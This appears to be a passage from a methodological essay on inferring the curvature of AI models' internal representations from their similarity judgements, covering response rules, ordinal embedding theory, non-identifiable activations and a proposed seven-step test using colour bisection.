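*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) discusses linking hypotheses, which are assumptions about how a model's outputs or internal quantities correspond to measured behaviour. The paper is about using AI models to explain human thinking, but we need a similar assumption to infer internal curvature from behaviour. We can't turn a rating of 6 into a distance without knowing how ratings change with distance.

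The best-known candidate comes from psychology. A bird stung by a bumblebee will avoid insects that look like it, and the more an insect differs from the bumblebee, the less likely the bird is to avoid it. In 1987, Roger Shepard proposed, as a universal law of generalisation, that this likelihood always falls steeply at short distances d in psychological space and then levels off. Most experiments have found an exponential curve, exp(−d), and some a Gaussian one, exp(−d²).

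The curvature we infer can depend on which of these two curves we choose. For example, the ring of four colours could instead have a similarity of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between opposites, on a scale from 0 to 1. If similarity is exp(−d), the distances are 0.69 and 1.39, a ratio of 2, which fits the equator of a sphere. If similarity is exp(−d²), the distances are 0.83 and 1.18, a ratio of 1.41, which fits a flat square.

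*Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization* (Carstensen, Favila and Frankland, 2025) tested the law on 24 vision models. It used six sets of 120 photographs, such as animals and furniture, for which people had rated the similarity of every pair. For each model, it measured the cosine distance between the photographs' activations in the final hidden layer, divided the pairs into 100 bins by distance, and fitted curves to the average ratings. A Gaussian curve explained 85% of the variation, an exponential 82% and a straight line 68%. All the models underestimated the similarity of very similar pairs, such as two photographs of giraffes.

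These results support a curve of the general shape Shepard proposed, but the two leading candidates fit almost equally well. The shape also depends on the choice of distance. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the square of straight-line distance, so an exponential curve in cosine distance is a Gaussian curve in straight-line distance. We therefore can't identify either the rule or the distance without knowing the other. The shape can also vary by layer. In *Evidence for Shepard’s Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models*, Carstensen, Frankland and Favila (2025) found that one network, VGG11, reliably showed a clear curve only in its last four hidden layers.

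Both studies compared the models' distances with human ratings, so they don't show how a model's own answers depend on its distances. A model's answers can also be distorted in ways that people's aren't. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, a much older model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A similar bias towards common numbers could distort a model's ratings.

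### What the order of distances can show

Researchers can avoid relying on the response rule by using only the order of distances, for example by asking whether A is more like B or C. But the surface of a sphere and a flat space with one more dimension still fit these answers equally well, as the example of points on a globe showed. In both fits the points lie on a spherical surface, and the fits differ only in whether the model compares distances along the surface or straight through the sphere.

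Flat space can fit almost any set of dissimilarities if the number of dimensions is unrestricted. *Some boundary conditions for a monotone analysis of symmetric matrices* (Lingoes, 1971) gives a simplified proof of Louis Guttman's theorem that any ranking of the dissimilarities among n items fits a flat space of at most n − 2 dimensions, even if the ranked numbers were never distances.

The double-centred table of squared distances shows why. Adding a constant to every squared distance keeps their order and shifts all n − 1 relevant eigenvalues by the same amount. We can choose the constant so that the smallest eigenvalue is zero, which leaves at most n − 2 dimensions. This can fail when distances are tied. If all the distances are equal, for instance, the eigenvalues reach zero together and the points collapse into one, so four equidistant points need three dimensions.

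Any ranking of the 21 distances between the days of the week therefore fits in five flat dimensions. For the 37 items in each of Victor and Conte's experiments, 35 dimensions would always be enough. Their fits used at most seven dimensions, so a good flat fit was not guaranteed.

Once the dimension is fixed, the order of the distances between items carries some information about curvature. *Geometry of Similarity Comparisons* (Tabaghi and Peng, 2020) defines a space's ordinal capacity, which describes how complex a pattern of comparisons the space can accommodate, and proves that it is related to the space's dimension and the sign of its curvature. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (Coda and Arias-Castro, 2026) shows that if items lie on a sphere of known dimension, complete comparisons determine their positions, up to rotation and reflection, as the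 number of items grows without limit. A finite set leaves a range of possible positions. The theorem also assumes that the items lie on a sphere, so it can't be used to test whether they do.

### A half-circle that correlates with a straight line

If we know the response rule and recover actual distances from a model's answers, we can correlate them with the distances between its activations. The correlation can be high even when the two sets of distances describe very different shapes.

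Seven points spaced 30 degrees apart on a half-circle of radius 1 form 21 pairs. The table compares their distances along the arc with their straight-line distances, and the last column gives the best linear prediction of straight-line distance from arc distance.

| Steps apart | Pairs | Along the arc | Straight line | Ratio | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
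| 2 | 5 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.57 | 1.41 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.09 | 1.73 | 0.83 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.62 | 1.93 | 0.74 | 1.98 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.14 | 2.00 | 0.64 | 2.32 |

The correlation over the 21 pairs is 0.98, and the rank correlation is exactly 1. The distances along the arc are the same as those between seven evenly spaced points on a straight line, so a correlation of 0.98 is compatible with one set of points lying on a straight line and the other being bent through 180 degrees. The bend changes the longest distances most, but only one pair is six steps apart, while fifteen of the 21 pairs are three steps apart or less.

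Neither shape has intrinsic curvature, but the same problem arises with surfaces, as the earlier comparison of squares on a sphere and in a hyperbolic plane showed. The ratio column is more useful than the correlation because the ratio would be the same at every distance if the two sets of distances differed only in scale. Here it falls from 0.99 to 0.64. A curvature study should therefore report how the mismatch changes with distance and how noisy the judgements are.

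Current data are much too coarse to be evidence about internal curvature. The forced-choice judgements that Schiekiera and colleagues collected had an average correlation of only 0.43 with the models' activations. Carstensen's vision models did better, explaining 87% of the variation in distances on a map of human ratings. But that figure was reached only after averaging within bins, which removes most of the scatter.

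### Different activations, same answers

Even perfect data on a network's behaviour may not determine its activations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how much the activations can vary when the behaviour is fixed, for the simple case of a two-layer linear network. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden representation W₁x, and the second multiplies this by W₂ to give the output.

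As Cain described, the first layer can stretch the hidden space and the second can undo the stretching. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer ignores it or cancels it out. Together, these freedoms allow almost any arrangement of hidden points. In one demonstration, a network placed items in a hierarchy perfectly while its hidden representations of the items formed the shape of an elephant.

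Braun and colleagues similarly manipulated a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. They also found changes that preserved every output exactly but left the similarities between hidden activations unrelated to the task.

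This freedom undermines comparisons based on representational similarity analysis (RSA). When the researchers moved linear networks at random among solutions to the same task, RSA scores involving the flexible solutions fluctuated unpredictably, even though the networks' outputs on the training data never changed.

The practical question is whether ordinary training removes the freedom to rearrange hidden points without changing the network's outputs. In linear networks, requiring good performance on new data did not remove it, and neither did requiring resistance to noise in the inputs, but requiring resistance to noise in the weights did. For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit has to multiply its input by 4. It can use weights of 1 and 4, or 2 and 2. Noise in either weight is multiplied by the other, so for inputs of typical size 1 the expected error grows with the sum of the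 squared weights, which is 17 for the first choice and 8 for the second. With many hidden units, minimising this error leaves only the freedom to rotate or reflect the hidden points, so the task and its data determine all the distances between them.

A preference for small weights also fixes the distances, though usually at different values. Training methods often favour small weights, so real networks may have less freedom than the elephants suggest. Cheng swapped activations between language models using only a rotation and a change of scale, which also suggests that their geometry is far from arbitrary. But *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) reports that recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, can perform a task equally well with very different internal solutions.

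### When the best fit comes from the wrong model

If several internal geometries are possible, a researcher could choose the one that best predicts behaviour. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how often this procedure picks the right answer. For each of 20 vision models, they fitted a matrix that transformed the model's activations to predict people's odd-one-out choices for THINGS images. Each fitted model then generated artificial choices with as much randomness as people's. For each set of artificial choices, Avitan and Golan fitted all 20 original models from scratch and checked whether the model that had generated the set best predicted new choices.

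With thousands of choices to learn from, they identified the right model less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With 100,000 choices the rate was still below 50%, and with 4.2 million it was below 80%. They made systematic mistakes, repeatedly picking one version of CLIP for data that other models had generated. Giving every model the same number of features did not help.

The models were hard to identify largely because of the flexible matrix. Restricting the matrix or leaving it out made them easier to identify but worse at predicting people's choices. The matrix can also change curvature, for example by turning a sphere into an ellipsoid. If activations predict judgements only after such a transformation, the fit is weak evidence about the curvature of the original activations.

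The simulations always included the right model among the 20 candidates, but a researcher studying a real AI model may compare flat, spherical and hyperbolic spaces when its geometry is none of these.

### Better judgements and their limits

If a space has midpoints, we can replace the unknown response rule with a weaker assumption. Le Gouic (2015), in *Recovering metric from full ordinal information*, considers spaces in which every two points have a midpoint, which lies half the distance between them from each. If we know the order of all the distances in such a space, we know the distances themselves, up to a common scale. We can measure them by repeated bisection, because each midpoint divides an interval into equal halves.

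Straight-line distances between points on a sphere don't meet this condition. On a sphere of radius 1, two points a quarter-turn apart are 1.41 apart in a straight line, but the point halfway between them on the surface is 0.77 from each, which is more than half of 1.41. The true midpoint lies inside the sphere, where there are no items. Bisection still gives the correct curvature for a sphere, because straight-line and surface distances rank pairs of points in the same order.

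On other surfaces, the method can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model's activations for a set of colours lie on a flat sheet bent into part of a cylinder of radius 1, and the model judges colours by straight-line distance. We choose three colours that form an equilateral triangle with straight-line sides of 1.41, and measure the median by bisection. The median is 0.839 of a side if one side of the triangle runs around the bend, and 0.853 if one side runs along the cylinder's axis. In flat space it would be 0.866, so we would infer curvatures of about −0.8 and −0.4 respectively, in units where the triangle's side is 1. Both are wrong, because a flat sheet still has zero intrinsic curvature after it is bent.

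Using smaller triangles doesn't solve this problem, because the shortening of straight lines across a bend and the effect of true curvature both shrink with the square of the triangle's size. One can still be mistaken for the other. Disagreement between the two orientations is a better warning sign.

Using several tasks also narrows the possible explanations for the behaviour. A rating task and a choice task may have different response rules, but if both depend on the same internal distances, a single geometry should fit both, with a separate rule for each. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that, in human data, a fit across many related tasks is harder to attribute to a convenient choice of linking hypothesis. When tasks give conflicting results, as GPT-4o's similarity ratings and its choices between quantities did, no single set of distances accounts for the model's behaviour.

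Changing the activations tests the second premise of the argument directly. The steering experiments showed that moving activations along a fitted curve can change answers in an orderly way, but none of them tested whether similarity judgements depend on distances along a surface.

### What a fair test would involve

A test of the whole argument could extend the matching experiment proposed earlier for colour patches of equal brightness, using an open vision-language model.

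1. **Fix the claim in advance.** The researchers choose the model, the prompt and the range of colours, and state how much the curvature may vary and still count as constant. They use half the colours to choose a layer and a way of measuring internal distance, and save the rest for the test.

2. **Check that the judgements behave like distances.** Reversing the order of the patches should not change the answers. Victor and colleagues give a further check that needs only choices among three items. If the model finds A more like B than C, B more like C than A, and C more like A than B, no symmetric distance can explain its choices.

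3. **Measure medians by bisection in each region.** If the side is 1 and the space is nearly flat, an error of 0.02 in the median changes the estimated curvature by about 0.55. Detecting a difference of 0.5 between two regions 80% of the time, with a 5% significance threshold, would then take about 20 triangles in each region.

4. **Run the procedure on simulated observers.** Besides spaces of constant curvature, these should now include a surface whose curvature varies and a bent flat sheet judged by straight-line distance. If the analysis often mistakes one for another, the researchers need more data or a weaker claim.

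5. **Predict the judgements from the activations.** The researchers fit a surface to the activations for the colours, estimate its curvature in each region and compare the results with matched random points. They then run the bisection procedure on the internal distances, once along the surface and once in straight lines, without adjusting anything to fit the model's answers. The predicted medians should match the measured ones.

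6. **Repeat the comparison with another task.** Triplet choices would be suitable. According to *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019), the number of comparisons needed for a map of n items in d dimensions grows in proportion to nd log₂ n. This product is about 1,300 for 100 colours in two dimensions, although the actual number could be several times larger.

7. **Change the internal distances.** The researchers stretch part of the colour surface in one direction by a known amount while the model runs. If judgements depend on these distances, the model should now choose a different colour to complete an equilateral triangle, and the stretched surface predicts which one. Equally large changes in directions unrelated to colour should have much less effect.

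If the behavioural estimates agree on one curvature but the activations predict different medians, the researchers would have found the geometry of the model's colour judgements, but the inference from behaviour to activations would have failed. If the predictions match and the intervention works, they would have good evidence about the curvature of one surface at one layer of one model. A result for colours would not extend to the model's representations of words.

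With a closed model, researchers can carry out only the steps that rely on answers and simulations. But they could first run the full test on a range of open models and record how often the curvature inferred from answers matches the curvature of the activations. If it matched in 18 out of 20 models, including ones built and trained in different ways, we could have some confidence in an estimate for a similar closed model. If it matched in only 8, we could infer little about the closed model's activations from the same answers.
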